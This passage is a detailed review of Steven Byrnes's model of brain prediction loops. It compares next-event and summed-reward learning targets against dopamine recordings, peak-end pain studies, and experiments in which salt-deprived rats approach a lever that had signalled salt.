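TLW objected that neurons can fire rhythmically even when their input is constant. TLW also thought slow learning was a poor fit for rare overrides, since a predictor that got one second of real evidence a week would hardly learn anything. Byrnes pointed out that the brain can replay an important memory many times. He also distinguished the speed of learning from the speed of the reaction. If the golfer's predictor learned a thousand times more slowly but balls hit the golfer a thousand times more often, the golfer would end up flinching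 just as fast. TLW answered that people learn from a handful of examples and never get thousands of repetitions.

Byrnes's better reply was that the body can't react in such a rapid wave. A startle begins within a fraction of a second but takes longer to end. If the teaching signal tracks the startle, a rapid wave in the predictor's output will come back smoothed out, and the mismatch will push the predictor away from the wave. This works only if the teaching signal tracks the reaction, because if the brainstem sends back an exact copy of the output, the wave returns intact.

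Byrnes noted that seizures have many causes and can begin in areas that he doesn't think make this kind of prediction, such as the hippocampus.

A simulation could test much of this. Byrnes says he ran through the algorithm in his head but has not simulated it. He is optimistic that the circuit would behave roughly as he describes, at least with suitable settings and perhaps minor changes.

### One predictor as the value function

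In Byrnes's array of predictors, one loop predicts valence, his term for how good or bad the current thought is overall. A thought with positive valence tends to persist and lead to action, while one with negative valence gives way to another thought. Byrnes calls the predictor's output the "valence guess" and the signal the brainstem sends back the "actual valence".

Suppose someone downstairs feels cold. They think of putting on a cosy sweater, spend thirty seconds walking upstairs, and put it on. The sweater feels warm and soft, and hardwired circuits produce pleasure in response. This is an override, and it trains the predictor to guess a positive valence for the idea of getting the sweater.

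It is harder to explain why the person kept climbing the stairs before anything pleasant had happened. In Byrnes's account, the brainstem had no evidence either way, so it deferred to the valence guess. That guess was positive because earlier sweaters had been pleasant, so the actual valence was positive too and the person kept going.

A textbook critic has separate signals for reward and value, but the actual valence is a mixture of the two. When the sweater goes on, or when someone stubs a toe, it works like a reward because it signals that something good or bad has happened. On the stairs, it works like a value because it depends on what the person expects. The 2024 version of the post treated "reward" as another name for what the value function should be outputting at that moment. The May 2026 revision instead describes valence as similar to a reward in one mode and a value in the other.

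Even an override may come from a thought rather than the outside world. Someone lying alone in bed can think of something funny and laugh, which is pleasant, and the brainstem overrides the valence guess with a positive signal. In a comment, Byrnes explained that primary reward can depend on other predictors that are in deferral, such as those for disgust or bodily arousal, but not on the valence predictor itself. He explains the behaviour of salt-deprived rats in the same way, with a prediction of salt overriding a bad valence guess.

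That exception matters for the comparison with a reward model. Even when the valence predictor's label doesn't come directly from its own output, the label may still depend on what other circuits have learned. If the disgust predictor is wrong, the valence predictor can learn from a mistaken label.

The valence predictor is closer to a critic than to a reward model, because it predicts the future and learns partly from its own later output. But it predicts the next override, whereas a standard critic predicts the sum of all future reward.

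### Power outages

In June 2026 Byrnes added a way to pause learning. Suppose someone doing maths homework considers taking the square root of both sides of an equation, and a fifth of a second later a phone alarm reminds them of an appointment. The two thoughts have different valences, but the thought of the appointment is no evidence about whether taking the square root is a good idea.

Ordinary TD learning would treat the appointment's valence as evidence about the square root. Suppose the valence guess for the square root was 0.4 and the valence of the appointment is −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of trying the square root would fall from 0.4 to −0.1, and the person might reject a good idea the next time it came up. If the learning rate drops to 0 for that moment, the value stays at 0.4.

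Byrnes calls this "TD learning with sporadic power outages". He thinks something like it is needed to explain how people can make progress on a plan, leave it, and return to it later. Otherwise, switching to another activity would keep changing the value of the plan they had left.

Byrnes suggests a mechanism in the striatum's cholinergic interneurons, a small population of cells that release the chemical acetylcholine. These cells usually fire steadily but sometimes pause. He thinks that the orienting reflex, which makes people turn toward a sudden noise, can trigger a pause, and that the pause implements the outage.

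The review he cites offers only limited support. Zhang and Cragg (2017), in *Pauses in Striatal Cholinergic Interneurons*, describe pauses in monkeys that began about 90 milliseconds after a cue and lasted about 200 milliseconds. They call the pauses' function "still elusive". They report that the pauses coincide with changes in dopamine firing that signal prediction errors. If a pause turned learning off, it would do so just when there was an error to learn from.

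Other researchers give the pause the opposite role. *Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning in a computational model of the striatum* describes a model in which connections can change only during brief windows that the pauses open. Zhang, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Accumbal acetylcholine signals associative salience during learning*, found evidence for a similar role in rats. They recorded acetylcholine and dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core while the rats learned which smells meant water. Acetylcholine began to dip at the smells after about 21 trials, but dopamine didn't distinguish the rewarded smell from the other until about trial 54. The size of the dips helped predict how much a smell's value changed after a dopamine response to reward. The researchers concluded that the dips help set the learning rate, with larger dips accompanying faster learning.

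Even the timing of the cholinergic pauses is disputed. Duhne, Mohebi and colleagues (2024), in *A mismatch between striatal cholinergic pauses and dopaminergic reward prediction errors*, recorded from identified cholinergic cells in rats and found that their pauses did not coincide with dopamine errors. In the ventral striatum, the cells' firing rose and fell with the size of the error, much as dopamine did.

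There is some evidence that acetylcholine adjusts learning in the ventral striatum, but little that a pause switches learning off. Byrnes could keep the outages by reversing the mechanism, so that learning stops when there is no pause. His argument from the homework example requires only that the brain can stop the update somehow.

### Where the loops might be

Byrnes places most of the predictors in the striatum and related structures, including part of the amygdala. He thinks most of this tissue predicts valence, and that a smaller share, in parts of the amygdala, the shell of the nucleus accumbens and the lateral septum, predicts particular bodily reactions. In his model, dopamine cells carry the teaching signals from the brainstem.

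As anatomical evidence, he quotes Heimer and colleagues, who in 2008 described how fibres from the accumbens shell and the extended amygdala spread out and make contacts all along their route. He would expect this if hundreds of small groups of cells each had their own target in the brainstem. However, a few widely broadcast signals might also need spread-out fibres, so the pattern doesn't show that there are hundreds of separate loops.

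Byrnes also cites dopamine cells that burst when something unpleasant happens. Verharen and colleagues found such bursts in five regions in 2020, and Byrnes believes four of those regions contain predictors of bodily reactions. The bursts could be error signals for those predictors, but a predictor of general danger would also need error signals, so this evidence, like the experiments on fear labels, doesn't distinguish between the two.

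Byrnes calls some of this evidence "suggestive" and says he has nothing very solid either way, but he feels strongly that he is broadly on the right track. In June 2026 he added that the model by Lee and colleagues was probably closer to his view than anything else in the literature, though far from a perfect match. In that model, varied dopamine signals all train a single forecast of reward.

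## Whether the prediction covers the next event or all future reward

Lee and colleagues' model forecasts all future reward, while Byrnes's predictors look only as far as the next event. A circuit in the amygdala or ventral striatum could be learning any of three targets:

- The next-moment target is the reaction or reward a fraction of a second from now. The golfer's flinch predictor learns this.
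- The next-event target is the next signal that the brainstem imposes, however long it takes to arrive. Byrnes's loop learns to predict this signal, the next override.
- The summed target is the discounted sum of all future reward. Only a circuit that learns this is a critic in the textbook sense.

Suppose an animal receives a reward of 1 now and a reward of 5 one step later, and gamma is 0.9. The summed target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The next-event target is 1, because it counts only the first reward. The next-moment target is also 1. If both rewards were a minute away, the next-moment target would be 0, but the next-event target would still be 1 without discounting.

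This difference could change what an animal chooses. If another option offers a reward of 2 and then nothing, an animal guided by the next event would take it, since 2 is more than 1, but one guided by the sum would wait for the 5.

The learning rules differ only in that TD learning adds the reward to the discounted next prediction, whereas Byrnes's switch uses one or the other. In effect, the switch treats each reward as if no more reward will follow.

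### Where the two targets agree

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The next event was therefore also the only event, so without discounting, predicting the next event and predicting all future reward both meant predicting the final result.

Byrnes points out that the two targets differ only in how earlier moves are recorded. With the summed target, each earlier move has a reward of 0, which adds nothing to the forecast. The next-event target requires that earlier moves have no reward signal at all, because a signal of 0 would count as an event and the program would learn that every position was worth 0.

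Byrnes also notes that each rule can produce the other's target if the reward can depend on the predictor's own value. In the example with rewards of 1 and 5, the forecast after the first reward is 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5. If the brainstem sent a summing critic a reward of 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, the critic's target would be −3.5 + 4.5 = 1, the same as the next-event target. If the brainstem instead sent Byrnes's loop an override of 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, the loop would learn the sum. An experiment can therefore distinguish the two targets only if researchers have some independent idea of what the reward signal is, such as one fixed amount per drop of juice.

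### Dopamine cells discount at different rates

Byrnes thinks the brain may discount delayed rewards, although his toy model doesn't. Without discounting, a next-event predictor would respond equally to a cue that water will come in half a second and a cue that it will come in ten seconds, but dopamine cells respond differently to the two.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice with four smells, each followed by water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). Across the 50 dopamine cells analysed in the ventral tegmental area, the average burst at the smell was smaller when the delay was longer. Some cells responded strongly only to the shortest delay, while in others the response declined gradually as the delay grew.

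The cells' discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At 0.56, water 3.75 seconds away is worth 11 per cent of its full value. Two of the cells had factors of 0.34 and 0.72, which would make the same water worth 2 and 29 per cent, respectively.

These differences seem to belong partly to the cells themselves. In a second task, mice watched a virtual corridor move past and received a reward after 7.35 seconds. Masset and colleagues recorded 43 cells in both tasks on the same day, and their discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45.

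*Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Sousa, 2024) describes similar results from 43 dopamine cells in six mice, with delays of 0, 1.5, 3 and 6 seconds. The published version is *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025). Five cells had estimated discount factors above 1, as if later water were worth more. Sousa suspects this came from testing too few delays, because three of the five had no trials with immediate water. The discount factors also shifted when the researchers removed the shortest or longest delay from the session, so they are not completely fixed.

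A single cell can respond equally to a small reward soon and a large reward later, but a group of cells with different discount factors can distinguish the two. Suppose one cell has a discount factor of 0.9 per second and another has a factor of 0.3. Whatever the size of the reward, the second cell's response is a third of the first cell's if the reward is one second away, and a ninth if it is two seconds away. Both teams used this principle to calculate, from the cells' responses to a smell, when the water would come. In Sousa's mice, the calculated time was earlier on trials when the mice started licking earlier.

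But neither experiment distinguishes the next-event target from the summed target, because only one delivery of water followed each smell. The results count against a next-event predictor that doesn't discount, but one that does would have produced the same responses as a critic.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* found signs of discounting in the wiring between the nucleus accumbens and the dopamine cells. When the experimenters stimulated accumbens cells for a long time, dopamine activity settled below its usual level, as TD learning with discounting predicts. If the stimulation acts like a steady forecast of 1 and the discount factor, gamma, is 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 at every step. In Byrnes's loop, which has no discounting, the error would be 0. The result favours discounting in this part of the accumbens, but it too is compatible with either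 target.

### Time horizons across the striatum

Discounting also varies by region. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (Mohebi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measured dopamine release in three parts of the rat striatum. In one task, five rats heard tones indicating that a sugar pellet was likely after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. Discounting was fastest in the dorsolateral striatum (the upper, outer part), slower in the dorsomedial striatum (the upper, inner part), and slowest in the ventral striatum. In the ventral striatum, the response to the 0.6-second tone was only slightly smaller than the response to an immediate pellet.

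The ventral striatum was also slow to distinguish tones that predicted food from tones that didn't. In another task, 13 rats heard tones that were followed by a pellet 75, 25 or 0 per cent of the time. After 15 days of training, dopamine in the ventral striatum still rose at the 0 per cent tone, while dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum dipped.

Mohebi and colleagues attribute this to a forecast that covers many trials. An average trial delivered half a pellet, counting the trials with no tone, which always delivered a whole pellet. If the forecast covers about 20 later trials, it includes about 10 pellets whichever tone has just played. The 75 per cent tone raises the total only to 10.75, so the tones are hard to tell apart. An artificial network with a long time horizon also learned the difference slowly.

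The rats' slow learning is evidence that the prediction has a long horizon, but not that it sums rewards, because a next-event predictor with slow discounting would have the same difficulty. After the 0 per cent tone, the next event would be a pellet one or a few trials later, and slow discounting would make that pellet worth nearly as much as one due in three seconds.

Mohebi and colleagues also mention that other researchers have seen a large dopamine burst in the ventral striatum at the start of a session, which slightly favours summing. A summing critic would produce a large burst because the first trial means that many rewards are coming, whereas a next-event predictor would forecast just one pellet. However, the start of a session may also cause a large burst simply because it is surprising.

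### Several rewards in a row

The closest existing test used monkeys that earned several rewards in a row. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons* (Enomoto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed recordings from a task in which monkeys searched for the one rewarding target among three, then could choose it again for one or two more rewards, depending on the monkey. The chance of reward was 17 to 33 per cent on the first try of the search, 76 to 89 per cent on the third, and above 90 per cent on the repeat trials.

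A next-event predictor's output should therefore be high on the third search trial and at least as high on the repeats. A summing critic's output should fall on the repeats, because fewer rewards remain. If all three rewards were certain and gamma were 0.66 per trial, the sum would be 2.1 before the first reward, 1.66 before the second and 1 before the third. The next-event target would be 1 before each reward.

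The monkeys' licking before the outcome followed the summed pattern, with a best-fitting gamma of 0.66. Many dopamine cells followed it too, and their responses to the start of a trial rose during the search and fell during the repeats. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes the original finding as the most complete match between dopamine responses and TD learning reported by then.

Not every cell added up future rewards. Enomoto and colleagues divided 51 dopamine cells by their depth in the midbrain. Of the 24 shallower cells, half had an average gamma of 0.07, so they responded to little beyond the current trial's reward. The other half averaged 0.73. Of the 27 deeper cells, 18 averaged 0.43 and nine averaged 0.96, so these nine counted later rewards at almost full value.

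This is the best evidence that some dopamine cells signal errors in forecasts of summed future reward, and it counts against Byrnes's claim that the brain's value function is much closer to a prediction of the next event. It leaves the question open for the ventral striatum, because most of the dopamine cells were in the substantia nigra, which mainly supplies the dorsal striatum, and the team's recordings from the striatum were also dorsal.

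### A stubbed toe

Byrnes argues for the next-event target using an example from everyday pain. A stubbed toe sometimes hurts for 20 seconds and sometimes for 40, but he doesn't think of the longer pain as twice as bad. Five minutes later, he wouldn't remember which was which. If the brain added up the pain over time, the longer one should have counted for about twice as much.

Discounting removes most of that difference. Suppose the pain is worth −1 each second. With a gamma of 0.9 per second, the sum from the moment of impact is −8.8 for 20 seconds of pain and −9.9 for 40. With Masset's average of 0.56, both sums are −2.3, and the difference is far too small to notice. The problem arises only if the pain is discounted very slowly, as with a gamma of 0.99, where the sums are −18 and −33.

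Summing future reward with a gamma of 0.56 per second would not be enough for an animal to plan for tomorrow, because it would discount tomorrow's events to practically nothing. This weakens the common argument that animals need summing to plan ahead. Byrnes imagines a tasty jelly bean that will cause a monster to bite his arm off tomorrow. A next-event predictor might seem to recommend eating it, because the next event is a pleasant taste. Byrnes replies that he would refuse because he would be thinking about tomorrow, which makes the whole plan seem bad. With a summing critic, he would also have to think about tomorrow to refuse.

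### The peak-end rule

Byrnes links the toe example to the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. In a 1993 study by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt but usually less. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one.

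Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in a hospital in 1996. Patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The examinations lasted from a few minutes to more than an hour. Patients' later ratings of the total pain correlated strongly with the pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes, but not with the duration.

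A summing critic that makes its forecast as the hand enters the water can't explain the preference for the longer trial, because the extra 30 seconds add pain and make the sum worse. Predicting only the next event doesn't explain it either. That event is the shock of the cold, which is the same in both trials, so volunteers should have had no preference.

Byrnes's account does better if the context stays the same throughout the trial. Suppose the thought "my hand is in the cold water" stays active and the predictor keeps learning from the pain. The pain is −1 per second for the first minute and −0.7 afterwards, with one update per second and a learning rate of 0.5. Just before the hand comes out, the next-event output is −1 in the short trial and −0.7 in the long one, so the long trial now seems better.

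However, a summing critic with the same constant context also gives a higher value to the long trial. With a gamma of 0.9, its output is −9.5 at the end of the short trial and −7.5 at the end of the long one. In both circuits, recent pain has partly overwritten what the predictor learned earlier. The constant context explains the effect of the ending, and the choice between the two targets makes little difference. Neither circuit gives extra weight to the peak pain unless it learns faster when outcomes are worse than expected.

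It is also doubtful that ratings of remembered pain measure a learned value. A patient rating a past colonoscopy is probably recalling particular moments. A predictor in the amygdala or ventral striatum could have learned something else, such as how strongly to react when the patient next enters the clinic. The volunteers' choice between two cold-water trials is closer to a test of value because it concerned what they would do next, but they could also have based it on moments they recalled. A better measure would be a reaction that doesn't depend on recollection, such as a change in heart rate at a cue that had come before the longer or shorter pain.

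### A test with two rewards

An experimenter could distinguish the targets with three cues. Cue A comes one second before a drop of juice. Cue B comes one second before an identical drop, and another drop follows one second after that. Cue C comes two seconds before a single drop. The table shows the predictions when each cue appears, assuming each drop is worth 1 and, where there is discounting, gamma is 0.56 per second.

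| Target | Cue A | Cue B | Cue C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next moment (0.3 seconds ahead) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next event, no discounting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Next event, with discounting | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Discounted sum | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.31 |

If the circuit sums future reward, the response to B should equal the sum of the responses to A and C. If it predicts only the next event, the response to B should match the response to A, however large the second drop is.

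Two drops a second apart might count as one long drink, which would make even a next-event predictor respond more to B. The experimenter should also try longer gaps, and look especially at cells that discount slowly. The time from each cue to the next trial should be the same, because a long forecast could include the next trial's juice. Another cue, for a single double-sized drop, would check that the cells can signal larger amounts, since a cell already firing at its maximum would respond equally to A and B whatever it predicts.

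The recordings should come from the ventral striatum and the dopamine cells that supply it, because Enomoto's results may apply only to the dorsal striatum. A version with one or two mild shocks could test the amygdala, but the experimenter would need to measure freezing separately from the animal's efforts to avoid the cue. An animal might freeze as much when it expects one shock as when it expects two, so equal freezing would not show that it expected the two outcomes to be equally bad.

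## What salt-deprived rats show about both comparisons

In most of the experiments so far, the outcome was as valuable to the animal during the test as during training, so a circuit that had learned "something good is coming" would have behaved just like one that had learned "juice is coming". If the outcome's value changes after training, the first circuit's prediction is out of date, but the second's is still correct, and another circuit can compute the juice's current value.

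Salt is well suited to this test. Very salty water disgusts a healthy rat, but a rat that is short of salt likes it.

### The lever and the salt water

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with a thin tube leading into the mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a pump squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution. Nothing followed a third lever. The squirts arrived whatever the rats did, so the learning was purely Pavlovian.

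The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that together mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Over 80 per cent of them stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when they taste sugar. Their behaviour toward the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever.

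Later that day the squirts resumed, and the rats now mostly liked the salty solution. Tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. The rats then had five days of free access to a weaker salt solution, which restored their salt balance. When the lever appeared again, it had lost most of its appeal, although the rats had not tasted the strong solution since the test.

### What each account predicts

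Suppose the salty taste is worth −1 to a healthy rat and +1 to a salt-deprived one, and the learning rate is 0.5.

A critic gives the lever a value of −1 by the end of training. The injections change the rat's body but not the connections that store this value, so the rat should still avoid the lever. If the lever then appears without salt, its value rises to −0.5 and then −0.25, but never above 0. The value can become positive only if the rat tastes salt in its new state. The first taste produces an error of 1 − (−1) = 2, which raises the value to 0, and the second taste raises it to 0.5.

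A reward model trained on the brainstem's past reactions makes the same error. Every label it received for this taste was −1, so it scores the taste, or the expectation of it, at −1. PVLV also fails, because its amygdala stores the value of the cue.

Suppose instead that the circuit predicts saltiness. It outputs 1 when the lever appears, whatever state the rat is in. A hardwired circuit in the brainstem multiplies that output by what salt is worth to the body at that moment:

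value of the lever = predicted saltiness × present worth of salt

The result is 1 × (−1) = −1 in a healthy rat and 1 × 1 = 1 in a deprived one, with no new learning.

| Account | Lever's first appearance during salt need | After many squirts during salt need | After salt balance returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | −1 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Reward model trained on past verdicts | −1 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
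| Saltiness predictor read by the brainstem | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| What the rats did | Approached | Approached no more than before | Largely lost interest |

A critic that took the body's salt level as an input could keep a separate value for the lever in each state. That would explain why the lever lost its appeal when the rats recovered. But it doesn't explain why the deprived rats approached the lever the first time, because the critic had never received a reward for salt in that state.

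Byrnes points out that a critic might still explain the result. Ordinary rat feed contains some salt, and the rats may at times have been slightly short of it. A critic might have learned from those meals that salt is good when the body needs it, and applied that to the lever. Byrnes doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

Another way to save the stored value is to adjust it when the cue appears. Berridge had helped to develop a formula for this in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). One version adds the logarithm of a factor called kappa, which reflects the present state of the brain and body:

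adjusted value = stored value + log(kappa)

In the state the rat trained in, kappa is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the levers' values don't change. If salt need raises kappa to 7.4, its natural logarithm is 2, and the salt lever's value goes from −1 to 1. But the same adjustment would raise the third lever's value from 0 to 2, and the rats ignored that lever. So kappa must apply only to cues for salt, which requires the brain to have stored which cues those are. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) also makes this point about the formula.

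So unless the rats had learned about salt need earlier in life, they must have linked the lever to something about the taste, and not only to a stored value. They may still have had a stored value of −1 for the lever, and Byrnes proposes that the prediction of salt overrode it.

### Activity in the reward circuits

Robinson and Berridge used another 21 rats, in four groups, to look for the brain areas involved. They counted cells containing Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. In salt-deprived rats that saw the salt lever, the count in the front part of the accumbens's inner shell was 1,700 per cent higher than in healthy rats, and the count in the ventral tegmental area was over 450 per cent higher. Salt deprivation without the lever had a much smaller effect on the inner shell and no significant effect on the ventral tegmental area. The orbitofrontal cortex, a region above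 the eyes involved in judging outcomes, also showed a large increase, but with so few rats it was not statistically significant.

The inner shell is a plausible place for a saltiness predictor, since it receives input from the hypothalamus. But Fos takes an hour or more to peak, so the counts can't show whether the cells were predicting a taste, signalling its value or responding to the rat's own excitement. An earlier experiment that Dayan and Berridge describe makes excited movement a less likely explanation. The cue for salt was a sound, so the rats had nothing to approach. Cells in the ventral pallidum, which receives output from the accumbens, still fired more, but only when rats that needed salt heard the cue.

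There is also direct evidence that the reward signal for salt depends on the body's state. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine cells fired less than usual when rats that weren't short of salt tasted it. After salt depletion, the same taste produced larger bursts than sugar did. This fits a hardwired rule for valuing salt, but these rats were tasting the salt, whereas Robinson and Berridge's rats only expected it.

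### Rats that had to taste first

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats often don't adjust to a new bodily state so quickly. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes one of their experiments. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one of which brought food pellets and the other sugar water. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats should now have preferred the action that brought sugar water, but they did so only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

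Psychologists call this incentive learning, or learning from experience what an outcome is worth in a particular bodily state. Hunger gives similar results. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. When he later tested them without delivering any food, hungry rats pressed no more than well-fed ones. Rats that had already eaten the food while hungry did adjust their pressing.

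We would expect this result if the rats relied on a stored value. They had learned the value of pressing for sugar water while hungry, and thirst alone didn't update that value.

The contrast between salt and other outcomes has exceptions on both sides. Robinson and Berridge note that salt-deprived rats have also failed to work for salt until they tasted it in that state. And when other researchers repeated the thirst experiment with weaker sugar water, the rats adjusted at once, without needing a taste first. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that this was because weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. If so, a learned value can spread to a similar drink, which makes Byrnes's worry about the salt in rat feed more serious.

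### Byrnes's explanation: how far away the outcome is

Byrnes thinks the brain has both kinds of circuit. In his model, the valence predictor can link an action to a distant result. The predictors of bodily events, such as a salty taste or nausea, work over shorter periods, and their output fades quickly if a delay or distraction comes before the event. The brainstem can apply its rules about salt or thirst only if one of these bodily predictions reaches it.

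Byrnes gives no figures, but suppose for illustration that a bodily prediction loses half its strength with each second of delay, and valence loses 5 per cent. Five seconds before the outcome, the bodily prediction would be at 3 per cent of its full strength and valence at 77 per cent. A rat that has to press a lever, walk to a food tray and open a flap would rely almost entirely on its stored valence.

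The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and was still in view when the salt arrived. A predictor that learned to respond to the lever just before the salt came would also respond when the lever first came out, because the lever looked the same throughout. The eight seconds therefore don't rule out a bodily prediction, though they might seem too long for one.

Balleine's 1992 experiment offers some support for this. Rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but seldom went into the food tray. Rats that had trained while full pressed slowly when they were hungry, but entered the tray often. The same rats therefore needed incentive learning for the lever but not for the tray, which was much closer to the food. A 1995 follow-up also found that incentive learning mattered more for actions further from the outcome.

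Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set out to find more watermelon, and felt ill only when he got close to the stalls. On Byrnes's account, the idea of watermelon still had a positive valence, and Dickinson's nausea predictor responded only when the fruit was near.

Byrnes has since said that this account was too simple. After gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would probably have felt queasy just thinking about it, so some bodily predictions in people must extend further into the future. Without a measured rate of fading, the theory can also fit many results after the fact.

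It also has to explain why the rats nibbled a lever that had never produced salt when they touched it. In a later comment on his post *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes suggested that the brainstem responds to the prospect of salt by strongly encouraging whatever the rat is thinking about. On this account, the rat was thinking about the lever because it had just appeared.

### Dayan and Berridge's explanation: a model of what comes next

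Dayan and Berridge contrast a simple critic, which they call model-free, with a model-based learner, which stores which events follow which and works out their value when needed. Researchers had long accepted that animals can use models to choose actions, but computational theories usually treated Pavlovian learning as model-free. Dayan and Berridge argue that the salt experiment shows Pavlovian learning can be model-based too.

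In their equations, a cue's value is the sum of each possible outcome's worth in the present bodily state, weighted by its probability. If the salt lever always leads to salt, the saltiness predictor does the same calculation, although a full model could continue through many more steps.

A variation on blocking supports the idea. If the food is swapped for a different one of equal value when the new cue is added, blocking weakens and the animal learns about that cue. A critic that predicts reward would have no error here, because the value hasn't changed.

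The model can be simple. Pavlov suggested that a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory areas as the outcome, and Dayan and Berridge consider this one of the simplest possible models. It may not even require the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 study by Wirsig and Grill in which rats without a neocortex still adjusted what they had learned when they became short of salt.

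Dayan and Berridge offer several possible reasons why rats often need to taste an outcome before they will work for it:

- The system that chooses actions may judge outcomes from memories of how good they were, and a rat has no such memory for a new state.
- The rat may be able to work out the new value but be unsure of it. A stored habit then wins until a taste removes the doubt. Pavlovian predictions may be more certain, because they don't depend on whether an action works.
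- Long training may blur the predicted outcome from "this sugar water" to "something tasty", which a change of state affects less.

The last idea has some independent support. In *Training-Dependent Change in Content of Association in Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioning*, Kim and Koh (2021) explain that the amount of training can determine whether a cue brings to mind the details of a reward or only its general appeal.

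### Where the explanations differ

For the salt lever, the two explanations are nearly the same. In both, the rat learns that the lever means salt, and an innate mechanism supplies the value of salt. The disagreement is partly about the word "model", which Byrnes reserves for what the cortex learns about the world and wouldn't apply to a hardwired rule about salt.

Byrnes differs more from Dayan and Berridge over when a rat needs incentive learning. Byrnes thinks this depends mostly on how close the outcome is, while Dayan and Berridge think it depends on whether the rat is choosing an action or reacting to a cue. Balleine's food-tray evidence doesn't settle the question, because entering the tray could be a Pavlovian reaction to nearby food.

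A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas doesn't settle the question either. Some rats pressed a lever for salt water and got plain water free, while others pressed for plain water and got salt water free. When the researchers made the rats short of salt and tested them without either drink, the need for salt increased pressing, but both groups pressed equally often. Knowing that the lever brought salt therefore can't explain the increase. Byrnes thinks the cage itself made the rats expect salt, which motivated them to take the most obvious action available, pressing the lever. Dayan and Berridge could give the same explanation, since the cage is a Pavlovian cue.

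A delay between the lever and the salt would better distinguish the explanations. The experimenter could retract the salt lever ten seconds before each squirt and train the rats until they clearly avoided it. Byrnes's account predicts that salt need would then do little to make them approach the lever. An explanation based on doubts about actions gives no reason for the delay to prevent the switch from avoidance to approach, because the rats still wouldn't have to do anything to get the salt. Dayan and Berridge leave open whether the mechanism can work across such a delay.

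The location of the saltiness predictor is also uncertain. Byrnes originally placed it in the amygdala, but later thought a loop through the ventral striatum and the anterior insula, a part of the cortex that processes taste, was more likely. The later proposal is hard to reconcile with Wirsig and Grill's results in rats, at least if the surgery removed the insula. *A bidirectional corticoamygdala circuit for the encoding and retrieval of detailed reward memories* supports the amygdala, because it traces rats' memories of specific foods to connections between the cortex and the basolateral amygdala.

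The salt experiment also doesn't show how the predictor learned. The salt arrived just after the lever, so the predictor could have learned from the tongue's labels alone or by bootstrapping. Second-order conditioning could help distinguish the two. If a light came before the lever, a bootstrapping saltiness predictor would learn to predict salt from the light, and salt need should make the light attractive as well. Dayan and Berridge report that changing a food's worth has less effect on second-order cues than on cues that came directly before the food. This suggests that earlier cues mostly acquire a reaction or a value rather than the identity of the food.

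### Recordings from single human neurons

If the brain stores identity and value separately, recordings might show them in different cells. *Encoding of predictive associations in human prefrontal and medial temporal neurons* (Aquino, Courellis and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 610 neurons in 12 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients saw one abstract picture, then another, then a video of a hand either dropping a sweet into a bag or arriving empty. They received real sweets afterwards. Picture A led to picture X three times out of four and to picture Y otherwise, while picture B did the reverse. Within each block of trials, either X or Y always led to a sweet and the other never did.

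Cells in the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobe, tracked how likely a sweet was. Some prefrontal cells also fired differently depending on which picture was coming next. *Single neuron correlates of learning, value, and decision in the human brain* (Aquino, 2022) reports that, in the same recordings, 11.6 per cent of the prefrontal cells (10 of 86) distinguished between the pictures likely to follow while patients looked at the first picture. About 5 per cent would do so by chance. In the amygdala, 7.9 per cent of cells (13 of 165) did so, which was not significantly above chance.

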